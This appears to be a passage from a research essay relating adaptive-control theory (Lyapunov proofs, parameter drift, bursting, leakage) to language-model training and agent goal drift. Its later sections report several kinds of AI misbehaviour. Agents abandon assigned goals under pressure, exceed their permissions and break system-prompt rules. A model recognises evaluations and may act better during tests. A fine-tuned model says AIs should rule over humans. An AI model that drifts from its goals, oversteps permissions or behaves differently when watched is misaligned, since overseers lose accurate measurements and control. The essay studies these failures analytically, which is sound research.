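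In the simplest task, each model had to keep a level near a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and the level then changed by a random whole number from −5 to 3. The model received one point for each unit it added. Whenever the level was more than 10 from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of the total deviation. A model can do well by adding the difference when the level is below the target and adding nothing otherwise. The level then never falls more than 5 below the target and rarely rises more than 10 above it. Both models mostly succeeded.

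They did much worse with two independent levels, A and B, although the same rule would work for each. In another task, they could divide up to 10 units between two growing totals at each step. Each total was worth less per unit as it grew, and they were penalized for letting the two diverge. The table shows some of the failures the paper presents.

| Task | Model | What the model did | End of the run |
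|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Did well for 41 steps, then kept adding to B | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Added more and more to B, usually 5 more each time | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gave everything to A from step 11 | A 1,076, B 154 |
| Two totals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Gave everything to B from step 6 | A 125, B 1,105 |

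These choices lost points, so the models weren't exploiting a loophole. By the end of Haiku's run, putting 10 units into A earned about 0.9 points, while putting them into B would have earned about 6.3. Haiku was also losing 460 points per step because of the imbalance.

In a fourth task, the models harvested a resource that grew back, up to a limit of 20 units. Haiku took too much, so less grew back. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its limit and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It could have taken 5 at every step, and the stock would still have returned to 20 each time.

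Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually don't recover once they start to fail. In the task with two targets, the model failed by continuing to add to a level when it should have waited. It didn't recover partly because it could not subtract from a level, and random changes lower a level by only 1 per step on average. A level 100 above its target would therefore take about 90 steps to return to the permitted range.

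Pihlakas and colleagues compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, but the run that ended 10,978 above the target suggests a different explanation. GPT-4o mini's last additions to B were 310, 315, 320 and 325. The task set no upper limit, so a model maximising B could have requested a million units at once. The additions look more like the continuation of a sequence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider this explanation, which they call "self-imitation drift", and say that their results concern behaviour rather than its causes. They note that the tasks don't really require the history, so removing it would be a good test, because a model that was copying its own earlier answers should then improve.

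The experiments have other limits. The paper shows selected runs rather than overall success rates, and stronger models might do better. The prompt also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" and gave them points for every unit they added, so the goal wasn't purely bounded. The argument for bounded goals concerns agents that actually have such goals, so the results are a poor test of it. But they show that describing a bounded goal in a prompt may not be enough to give a model one.

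### When small changes have large effects

The models performed better when the prompt included one extra sentence saying that it was beneficial to balance the totals. Nobody could have predicted the size of that improvement from the length of the sentence. In the heated room, by contrast, doubling a sensor error doubles its effect on the heating. Much of control theory relies on small causes having small effects, at least near an equilibrium.

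Small changes to code often have large effects. Changing "older" to "newer" in a command to delete files older than 30 days removes all the recent work instead. A missing bracket can make all 40 tests fail and take one keystroke to fix, while a single failing test may take a week of redesign. The number of failing tests is therefore a poor guide to how much of the code the agent needs to change. It also isn't clear what would count as a "small disturbance" to a program.

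Some control arguments don't need a measure of distance. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues, for example, requires only a set of states that the system never leaves. This is a better reply than proposing a smoother measure, such as a classifier's score, which can miss the one word that matters.

A coding agent can use the same idea. Suppose its software saves the program before each edit and keeps the edit only if fewer tests fail. If the tests are reliable and nobody else changes the code, the number of failures can never rise. An agent that starts with three failing tests can keep at most three edits before they all pass, however unpredictable its edits are. This is selection inside a loop, and it works because the software can undo a bad edit. The agent may still get stuck, because some repairs have to break other tests temporarily. The guarantee also covers only what the tests measure.

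## Why can a controller that learns become unstable?

Control engineers often prove that a loop is stable by finding a quantity that cannot rise while the loop runs. If a coding agent keeps only the edits that reduce the number of failing tests, that number is such a quantity. The proof is harder when the controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, and a small influence that the designer left out of the model can invalidate the proof.

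### Proving that a loop is stable

An equilibrium is *stable* if small disturbances cause only small departures from it. If the departures also fade away, it is *asymptotically stable*. Suppose the heated room's proportional controller has a gain of g, and let e be the room's departure from its resting temperature. In each step,

e(next) = (0.9 − g) e

With the original gain of 0.4, the departure halves at every step. It fades whenever the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so the gain has to be below 1.9. Between 0.9 and 1.9, the room overshoots at every step, but by less each time.

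At a gain of 0.4, the square of the departure from equilibrium, V = e², falls by three-quarters per step. Engineers call V a *Lyapunov function* because it is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the system runs. Finding such a function proves that the equilibrium is stable without solving the system's equations. If the function always falls when the system is away from equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

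Now suppose the thermometer's reading reaches the controller one step late:

e(next) = 0.9 e − g e(previous)

The delay lowers the limit on the gain from 1.9 to 1.0. At a gain of 1.2, for example, the prompt controller turns each departure into one 30% as large on the opposite side. With the delay, the swings grow by about 10% per step, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone. The square of the current departure also no longer works as a Lyapunov function, because the room can pass exactly through its resting temperature and keep going. A proof of stability therefore needs a function of both the current and the previous temperature.

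A gain of 1.2 is therefore safe in the designer's equations and unsafe in the room, if the equations omit the delay.

### An optimal controller without a safety margin

A *stability margin* is the amount by which the real system can differ from the designer's model before the loop becomes unstable. Optimal controllers seemed to have large margins. In the earlier example, dx/dt = x + u, any gain above 1 stabilises the loop, but an optimal gain is at least 2 if the cost function penalises deviation and effort separately. An optimal controller therefore keeps the loop stable even if its actuator delivers only a little more than half the intended force.

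Theorists had shown that this holds in general for linear systems with quadratic costs. The guaranteed margins are a factor of two (6 decibels) in gain and 60 degrees in phase, which means the response to an oscillation can lag by a sixth of a cycle. With a gain of 2, the system above tolerates a delay of about 0.6 time units.

Those guarantees assume that the controller measures every state variable. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no guaranteed margins remain when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

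Doyle proved this with a counterexample that has two state variables and one sensor. A system of that kind is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u

where the sensor reads only x₁. Let the cost be 60(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and let the same random noise push both variables, with 60 times the intensity of the noise in the sensor. The optimal controller then becomes unstable if the actuator is slightly more than 1% stronger than the designer assumed. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the best controller for the same cost would work with an actuator a quarter as strong, or with one any amount stronger.

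The filter causes the trouble because it calculates its estimate partly from the action the controller just took. If the action didn't have the effect the model predicted, the estimate is wrong, and this controller responds very strongly to its estimate. Many designs with a Kalman filter have good margins, but an engineer has to check each one.

### A gain that rises until the loop fails

Adaptive controllers came out of work on high-performance aircraft in the 1950s, because no fixed gain suited every flight condition. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, an early design from 1958 put an outer loop around an ordinary controller and adjusted a parameter in whichever direction reduced the error. Engineers soon found that this rule could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, so they turned to rules derived from Lyapunov functions.

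One of the simplest such rules controls dx/dt = ax + u when nobody knows a. Any gain above a would be stable, so the controller raises its gain for as long as there is an error:

u = −kx
dk/dt = x²

Let K be any number greater than a, and let V = x² + (k − K)². Then

dV/dt = −2(K − a)x²

This is never positive, so neither x nor k can grow without limit, and one can show that x goes to zero. The designer has to know which way the actuator pushes, because if it were wired backwards, raising the gain would make the error grow faster.

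The proof doesn't determine the final value of k. When a is zero, x² + k² stays constant, so a controller that starts with k = 0 and an error of 3 finishes with a gain of 3, and one that starts with k = 0 and an error of 1 finishes with a gain of 1. The final gain reflects the initial error, so we can't learn anything about the system from it. Annaswamy and Fradkov see this as an advantage, because the controller can behave safely before it has learned the correct parameters, or even if it never learns them.

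Now keep a at zero and add two things that the designer left out, a constant push of 1 and a delay of 0.1 time units:

dx/dt = u + 1
u = −k x(t − 0.1)
dk/dt = x²

The push leaves a lasting error of about 1/k, as in the heated room under proportional control. The gain k therefore rises at a rate of about 1/k², so it grows roughly as the cube root of 3t.

| Time | Gain k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
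| 72 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 333 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,125 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 1,290 | 15.7 | 0.064 |

With a delay of 0.1, a fixed gain is stable only up to π/0.2, or about 15.7. The controller's performance improves for almost 1,300 time units and peaks when the gain reaches that limit. After that, small oscillations grow instead of fading. In the next 100 time units, a ripple too small to notice grows about 10,000-fold. The larger swings increase x², which raises the gain even faster.

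The Lyapunov proof fails only when the error is small. The constant push adds 2x to dV/dt, making it −2Kx² + 2x. This is positive when x is between 0 and 1/K, so V can rise only in that range. Larger errors still shrink, as long as the delay is negligible.

This slow movement of k is an example of *parameter drift*. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare it to an integral term that winds up, because the gain is a running sum of squared errors and the push keeps the error from reaching zero. Without the push, the error would fall to zero and the gain would stop rising.

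### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable from any starting point. Rohrs's MIT doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), examined what happened when the proofs' assumptions failed. One assumption was that the designer knew the order of the plant, roughly its number of state variables. Real plants always have small delays and fast dynamics that the designer's model omits.

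Rohrs found two kinds of signal that could drive the gain up without limit until the omitted dynamics made the loop unstable. One was a reference signal (a set point that changes over time) that oscillated at certain frequencies. The other was a disturbance in the measured output, either constant or at any frequency. His simulations included disturbances of only a few millionths.

In the version that later authors usually cite, the designer models the plant as dy/dt = −y + 2u, and with this model the loop is stable at every positive feedback gain. The real plant also has two faster state variables, which make the loop unstable at gains above about 17. The example with the delay fails for the same reason.

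Rohrs concluded that none of the algorithms he studied "can be used with confidence in a practical control system design". That was fair, but engineers have since modified the algorithms so that their parameters stay bounded even when the model omits some of the system's dynamics.

Adapting more slowly may look like an easy remedy, but Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, showed that drift can occur at arbitrarily low adaptation rates. Suppose a controller adjusts one parameter using an oscillating signal, and the effect of the parameter's error arrives 0.1 time units late. If the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle, the adjustments reduce the parameter's error on average. If it is between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle, they increase it. For a signal made of several waves with amplitudes A and frequencies ω, slow adaptation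 is stable if

Σ A² cos(0.1 ω) > 0

For example, a wave of amplitude 1 that repeats every 4 time units contributes 0.99. A wave of amplitude 0.8 that repeats every 0.2 time units contributes −0.64, and the adaptation is stable with both waves present. Raising the fast wave's amplitude to 1.2 changes its contribution to −1.44 and makes the adaptation unstable. Halving the adaptation rate would then halve the speed of the drift without reversing it. Filtering out the fast wave would remove the cause of the drift, and Kokotovic and colleagues suggest filters for this purpose.

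### When the data don't reveal the parameters

Suppose the room has an indirect adaptive controller that doesn't know how fast the room loses heat or how strong its heater is. It assumes

change in temperature = a(T_out − T) + bu

and estimates a and b while it works. The true values are 0.1 and 1. At each step, it chooses the heating that should bring the room to 18 degrees in the next one.

When it is 10 degrees outdoors and the room rests at 18, the heater setting is 0.8. The estimates then fit the data perfectly if 8a = 0.8b, so 0.05 and 0.5 fit as well as the true values do. All these pairs also give the correct heating for a room at rest. They differ in how the controller responds to a departure:

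| Estimated a | Estimated b | Each departure is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | −0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

A controller that underestimates its heater responds too strongly, and below b = 0.5 the loop is unstable. Small fluctuations combined with noise can move a and b together down this table without producing an error large enough to correct them. If someone then opens a door and changes the temperature by 0.1 degrees, the next departures are −0.15, 0.23 and −0.34. These swings are informative enough to separate a from b, so the estimates improve and the temperature settles. Engineers call such an episode a *burst*, and the drift can begin again afterwards.

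To rule this out, the data must have *persistent excitation*, which means that the inputs vary enough to reveal every parameter. Write φ₁ for T_out − T and φ₂ for u. There must be a window length and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length and for every pair of numbers p and q,

Σ (pφ₁ + qφ₂)² ≥ α(p² + q²)

The errors in the two estimates are p and q, and the condition requires that no combination of errors go undetected. The room at rest violates this condition because φ₁ is always −8 and φ₂ is always 0.8, so errors of p = 0.1 and q = 1 cancel.

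Good control keeps things steady, so it tends to remove excitation, the variation a controller needs to learn the parameters. The controller can restore excitation by deliberately varying the heating, but this disturbs the room. Feldbaum described the same conflict between probing and caution.

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proved that, without excitation, the size of a burst need not depend on the size of the disturbance. Suppose an output y equals θw plus a disturbance, where the true θ is 1 and w is an input that the estimator observes. While w fluctuates between −0.01 and 0.01, a disturbance that is always three times w makes the data look exactly as if θ were 4. The estimate moves to 4 without any visible error. When w later jumps to 1, the prediction is wrong by about 3. A disturbance one-tenth the size could cause the same error if the earlier fluctuations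 in w were also one-tenth the size. The size of the worst burst depends mainly on how far the estimate is allowed to move from the true value.

This result covers a wide class of algorithms that learn correctly when the data are rich and that adapt at a limited speed. It assumes a worst-case disturbance, chosen to mislead the estimator, so typical disturbances may do much less harm.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, shows that a burst doesn't need a fluctuating disturbance at all. In his simplest example, the process is

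y(next) = 1.5y + c + u

but the controller's model has no c. The controller estimates the coefficient of y and tries to hold y at 1. It can do so only by attributing the missing constant to the coefficient, so the estimate heads towards 1.5 + c. Near that point, each departure is multiplied by about −c. With the settings he uses for one of his plots, the system settles if c is 0.9. Above about 0.95, the output cannot rest at 1. It stays near the target for a while, breaks into large swings that pull the estimate back, and then repeats the cycle.

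Åström also studies stable systems whose coefficients fluctuate at random, as they do when sensor noise affects an adaptive controller's parameters. The errors have a fat-tailed distribution, so very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve, and with enough noise their variance is infinite. A long period of small errors is therefore weak evidence about how large the next burst will be.

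### Leakage, dead zones and projection

Engineers have three common ways to stop a parameter from drifting. *Leakage* continually pulls the parameter back towards zero or another chosen value. A *dead zone* turns off adaptation when the error is small, since a small error may be only noise. *Projection* keeps the parameter within a range that the designer considers safe.

The table shows the result of applying each of them to the gain that failed near t = 1,290. The last column gives the results with a constant push of 2 instead of 1.

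| Remedy | Final gain | Lasting error | With the push doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Shrinks until the loop fails | Reaches the limit near t = 320 |
| Leakage: dk/dt = x² − 0.001k | 10 | 0.10 | The gain heads for 15.9 and the loop becomes unstable |
| Dead zone: no adaptation when the error is below 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | Gain 10, error 0.20 |
| Projection: k may not exceed 12 | 12 | 0.083 | Gain 12, error 0.17 |

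Leakage holds the gain k near 10, where its growth, 1/k², equals the leak, 0.001k. This leaves a lasting error of 0.1, and the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbance will be to choose the leak. The designer needs the same knowledge to set the dead zone, since a push of 4 would let the gain rise to 20 with the one used here. Projection works here for a push of any size, but only if the designer knows that a gain of 12 is safe, which requires knowing something about the delay.

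Leakage can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that bursts can occur because of the leakage alone. (The σ-modification is its technical name.)

Suppose the system is dx/dt = x + u, which needs a gain above 1 to be stable, and the leak is 0.01k. If the gain is 3 and the error has almost vanished, x² is too small to offset the leak, and the gain falls below 1 after about 110 time units. The tiny remaining error then grows until x² pushes the gain back up. This growth recurs in bursts that gradually shrink, and x eventually settles at 0.1 instead of zero.

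Tsakalis compared several remedies in a simulation that alternated 85 time units of quiet drift with 15 time units of a large reference signal that exposed the drift. Projection onto a fixed range allowed large bursts of error because the range included unstable parameter values. A dead zone made the bursts much smaller but increased the average error.

The controller with the best results had two estimators. One adjusted the parameters, and the other used past measurements to narrow the range of values they could take. The controller's bursts were small and its average performance stayed good, but it relied on the real system's parameters staying constant. If the room's insulation wears out while the temperature is steady, no estimator can detect the change until something disturbs the room, and the range set by old measurements may exclude the new correct values.

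### Do these results apply to trained networks?

A network in training has a feedback loop even without a physical environment. Suppose a weight is off by w and the training loss is ½cw². Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce the loss, multiplies w by 1 − ηc at each step, where η is the learning rate. Training diverges if η is above 2/c, just as the room becomes unstable when its gain is above 1.9.

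For an adaptive controller to become unstable, there must also be a second loop, in which the changed parameters affect the data used to change them again. Reinforcement learning has this loop because a changed policy reaches different situations and earns different rewards, but fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does not. Once developers stop changing the weights, neither loop is active, though a model's behaviour can still shift during a long task as its context grows.

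Annaswamy and Fradkov report that most stability proofs for controllers containing neural networks assume that only the last layer adapts, because a simple quadratic Lyapunov function can then still work. Very few results cover networks that also adapt their hidden layers. If a network is trained extensively on one plant and the plant then changes in an unforeseen way, Annaswamy and Fradkov consider the loop highly prone to bursting and call its analysis an open problem. Their argument is theoretical and concerns controllers of physical systems, and they report no experiment on language models.

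Developers can save copies of a network and go back to an earlier one, which the controller with the rising gain could not do. If someone had stored the gain at t = 333 and stopped adapting, the error would have stayed at 0.1 indefinitely. But the error was still shrinking then, so nobody watching it would have had a reason to stop. Going back to a saved copy helps only if somebody measures the property that is getting worse.

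### A penalty that resembles leakage

Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that leakage-like terms are equivalent to *regularisation* in machine learning, where a penalty on the squared size of the parameters keeps them small. Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often use a different penalty, which keeps the model close to a *reference model*. This is usually the model as it was before that stage of training. If P(y) is the trained model's probability of giving reply y and P_ref(y) is the reference model's, they maximise the average of

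reward(y) − β ln(P(y)/P_ref(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model then gives each reply with a probability proportional to

P_ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model cheats on a task 1% of the time, and cheating earns one point more than an honest attempt. With β at 1, the trained model cheats 2.7% of the time. With β at 0.2, it cheats 60% of the time. The penalty limits the change without preventing it, and it would limit a desirable new behavior just as much. Leakage has the same drawback, because it lowers the gain even when the system needs a higher one.

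Leakage acts directly on a parameter at every moment, even when the data contain no information about that parameter. The reference-model penalty instead acts on the model's replies, and only on replies to the prompts used in training. Changes to the weights can therefore alter the model's behaviour on other prompts without adding to the penalty.

### Changes that training did not aim for

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run, although the training did not target it. Tests serve as the developers' sensor in the control loop. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, in which case the measurements are accurate only for its behaviour during tests.

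A reference-model penalty would do little to stop a change of this size. Moving one property from 2% of replies to 20.6% requires an average log ratio of only 0.31 per reply, or about 0.0003 per token in a 1,000-token reply. A penalty strong enough to prevent that would probably prevent most useful learning too.

Narrow fine-tuning can have broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also gave harmful advice and said that AIs should rule over humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were like this. A model trained on similar code didn't change in this way when the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security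 class.

This resembles the room, where many pairs of a and b fit the data. The original examples fit both an assistant that writes flawed code and one that is generally hostile to its users. The examples with a legitimate request separate the two explanations, as a change in temperature separates heat loss from heater strength. So the idea behind persistent excitation carries over quite well, although nobody can check the formal condition for behaviour this broad.

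Parameter drift is a poorer match. In the adaptive examples, a disturbance moves a parameter while the controller makes no progress on its task, or makes progress that would be safe only if the designer's model were correct. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model learned what the examples taught, and the broad change was a side effect. The examples were fixed in advance, so the model's new behaviour could not have produced data that changed it further. Neither case shows the pattern of a burst, in which a large error corrects the parameters and the drift starts again.

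Two percentages from one run aren't enough to tell whether evaluation awareness would keep rising, level off or fall. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help explain the rise. If noise was moving the weights in directions that the reward didn't constrain, awareness should rise in some runs and fall in others, by varying amounts. If it rises in every run, the cause is more likely to be what the training rewards, and a penalty that only slows the change would leave that cause in place.

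## Do language model agents drift from their goals, and does the drift correct itself?

Fixed weights rule out parameter drift, but an agent's behaviour can still shift as its context grows. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective. To measure it, researchers need a task in which each action clearly serves either that objective or a different one.

### A fund manager under pressure

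Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context), is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent reads the latest prices and news and trades stocks. Stocks that serve one goal are bad for the other. The agent also receives emails and news articles containing arguments for the goal it was not given, but no orders to switch.

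The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a run that beats its baseline scores 0. That floor slightly inflates the averages. For example, if one run falls 0.1 below its baseline and another rises 0.1 above its own, their average score is 0.05 instead of 0.

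Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for 30 steps. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A manager who has to maximise profits might still reasonably listen to investors who worry about pollution, so this wasn't necessarily disobedience. The drift nearly vanished with stronger prompts, such as one that described profit as the "one and only goal" and instructed the agent to ignore emissions completely.

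Agents were worse at returning to a goal than at keeping one. In a second experiment, their instructions were to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps of pursuing profits, or more than 90,000 tokens, its only lapse was sometimes keeping a few of the old stocks. All the agents were worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones.

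### Losing the instruction or copying the past

The amount of text between the instruction and the current step doesn't explain the drift on its own. When Arike and colleagues replaced the trading history with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. Length could still matter when the text in between has some content, because a repeated token is easy to ignore.

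Agents might also copy their own earlier behaviour. In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences. Agents did worse afterwards when the context contained more of these sentences, and the models that drifted most in the main experiment tended to be affected most. But an agent that copies meaningless sentences makes no trades, so it gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal is. The test therefore shows that models copy, but is weaker evidence that copying makes them drift towards profits. Most of the correlations also weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

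In another experiment, GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Both results fit the copying explanation, and so does GPT-4o mini's habit of adding five more units each time in the homeostasis experiments. But Sonnet's history also contains better reasoning about the goal, and that may be what helped GPT-4o mini.

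### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a different score. The original score is cumulative, so an agent that invested wrongly for 15 quarters and correctly for the next 15 would still end at about 0.5. Menon and colleagues score the fund's current investments at each step, so an agent that recovers fully returns to 0.

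Under the original kind of pressure, every newer model's drift stayed at almost exactly zero for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 steps while drifting from its goal. The new model saw the whole history and managed the fund for 10 more steps under the same pressure. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Models that reason in writing before they act did better, although the "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal without fully acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so running ten random seeds barely tests how much the details of the inherited history matter.

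In the goal-switching experiment, the newer models all detected the end of the temporary phase. When they continued from GPT-4o mini's history in the longest version, which had a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten steps. The others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. If three-quarters of the fund is still in the wrong stocks, the score is 0.75, even if every recent purchase was correct. This counts as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5 mini often failed under pressure without that requirement in the prompt, but consistently succeeded with it.

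Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while staff messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most of the newer models resisted the pressure for 45 steps. Among models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think this task was easier because it mainly required sorting. Past mistakes may also matter less here because the agent can reorder the queue at every step, whereas a portfolio stays wrong until the agent sells.

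### Other tests of agents in 2026

The newest models in the trading experiments date from 2025. Studies of later models use other tasks, so their figures don't show whether newer agents drift more or less than GPT-5.1.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies agents that resume a task after doing something else. These agents sometimes stop following a safety constraint from earlier in the session, even though nobody has tried to mislead them. The failure occurred in all seven models across 412 test cases, and its rate reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5.

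*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their permissions, running each task four times. Three models drifted in more than half of their runs. On tasks where they drifted at least once, these models drifted in an average of 83% to 86% of runs. If drift occurred purely by chance, that average would be about 62% for a model that drifted in 60% of all its runs, and 85% for one that drifted in 85%. The result is therefore good evidence that the same tasks repeatedly cause drift only if the models' overall rates are well below 85%. If the same tasks do keep causing drift, running them again won't fix it.

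*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests coding agents with code comments that argue against a rule in the system prompt. The agents readily broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but they resisted pressure to compromise either. Violations tended to become more frequent over time, particularly under pressure.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually settles at a stable level. They measure how far a model's predictions differ from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the original goal. If the tested model gives the next token y a probability q(y) and the reference model gives it p(y), the divergence is

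D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

D is zero when the two models agree. If the model gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, D is 0.37. D measures disagreement with GPT-4.1, and a model can disagree with GPT-4.1 without having abandoned its goal.

They describe the change from turn to turn as

D(next) = D + g(D) + noise − δ

where δ is the effect of a reminder, and g pulls D back when it gets too high. In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns in three formal bullet points, while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, models played the customers of a shop or an airline in conversations of about ten turns. The divergence went up and down in both tasks, but it didn't keep growing.

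To look for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rewriting data:

change in D = a + bD

They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force and −a/b as the equilibrium.

A series with no restoring force can give the same result. Suppose D is the roll of a die. After a 6, the next roll averages 3.5, so the average change is −2.5. After a 1, it is +2.5. The slope of the change against the current value is −1, although nothing pulls the die back towards 3.5. For any series of independent random values with variance σ², the change has variance 2σ² and its covariance with the current value is −σ². The correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so the fitted line explains half the variance in the change.

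The fitted values look much like this. The last column is the rank correlation, which is about −0.69 for independent values from a bell curve.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium | Variance explained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 | −0.75 |
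| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 | −0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 | −0.82 |
| Independent noise | | −1 | Its average | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Dongre and colleagues say the correlations are below −0.7, which is true of four of the six. The six average −0.70, almost exactly what noise would give. Eight turns provide only seven changes, so individual fits should vary a lot. Even a random walk, which wanders without limit, tends to produce a negative slope in a series this short.

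A slope near −1 suggests that a bad turn has no effect on the next one, which would be good, but slow drift can produce about the same slope over a few turns. Suppose the true divergence rises by 0.3 per turn, while random variation has a standard deviation of 4, close to the unexplained variation for Llama 3.1 70B without reminders. The divergence would rise by only 2.1 from the first turn to the eighth, and the fitted slope would still be about −1. After 100 turns, the divergence would be 30 higher.

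The experiment is still evidence against rapid, runaway growth. A departure that doubled every turn would be 128 times as large by the eighth, and the experiment showed nothing close to that. *AMEL* (2026) tests longer conversations, in which models judge items after 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The resulting bias stayed about the same as the history got longer, which *AMEL* describes as consistent with an equilibrium. This suggests that the bias appears early and then stops growing, but not that the model returns to its original behaviour.

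Researchers could test directly whether drift corrects itself by copying a conversation, inserting a misleading message into one copy, and then sending the same messages to both. If the difference between the replies halves with every turn, the disturbance is fading. The theory in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) can't replace this experiment because its definition of drift includes a restoring term, which assumes that drift corrects itself.

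### Reminders as corrective inputs

Restating the goal is the simplest way to correct drift. In the rewriting task, reminders at turns 3 and 6 lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The equilibrium at 17.6 is also unstable. With a slope of −2.44, the fitted equation multiplies each departure from equilibrium by −1.44, so the swings would grow, as they do in the heated room when the gain is too high.

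Dongre and colleagues also give a formula for the maximum distance between the divergence and its equilibrium. When the reminders are stronger than the noise, this maximum eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. They present the formula as an illustration rather than a universal result, but it can't support their claim about strong reminders.

The customer simulations are better evidence that reminders help. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another language model, acting as judge, also rated the replies 0.47 to 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale. In some cases the drift resumed afterwards.

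These reminders came at fixed turns whether or not the model had drifted. A feedback version would send a reminder only when it detected drift, so it would need a sensor, and the agent itself may be a poor one. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in agents. Asking the affected models to reflect on their answers reduced the influence of this material by as much as 45% in some cases but increased it by 14% in another. A check in a separate context, without the planted material, reduced it by 20% to 79%.

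Whether an influence fades on its own seems to depend on its type. In ten runs with Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected every run after ten turns. The share of runs affected by a planted persona fell from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected all the false facts, though some other models didn't. Some of the planted material was in the system prompt, which an agent has good reason to follow, so persistence wasn't always a failure of self-correction.

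Another option is to keep the goal outside the conversation. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent without a separate store for its commitments abandoned its own plan at almost every step. However, the agents didn't complete their tasks even with the store, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the store would help an agent that can complete them.

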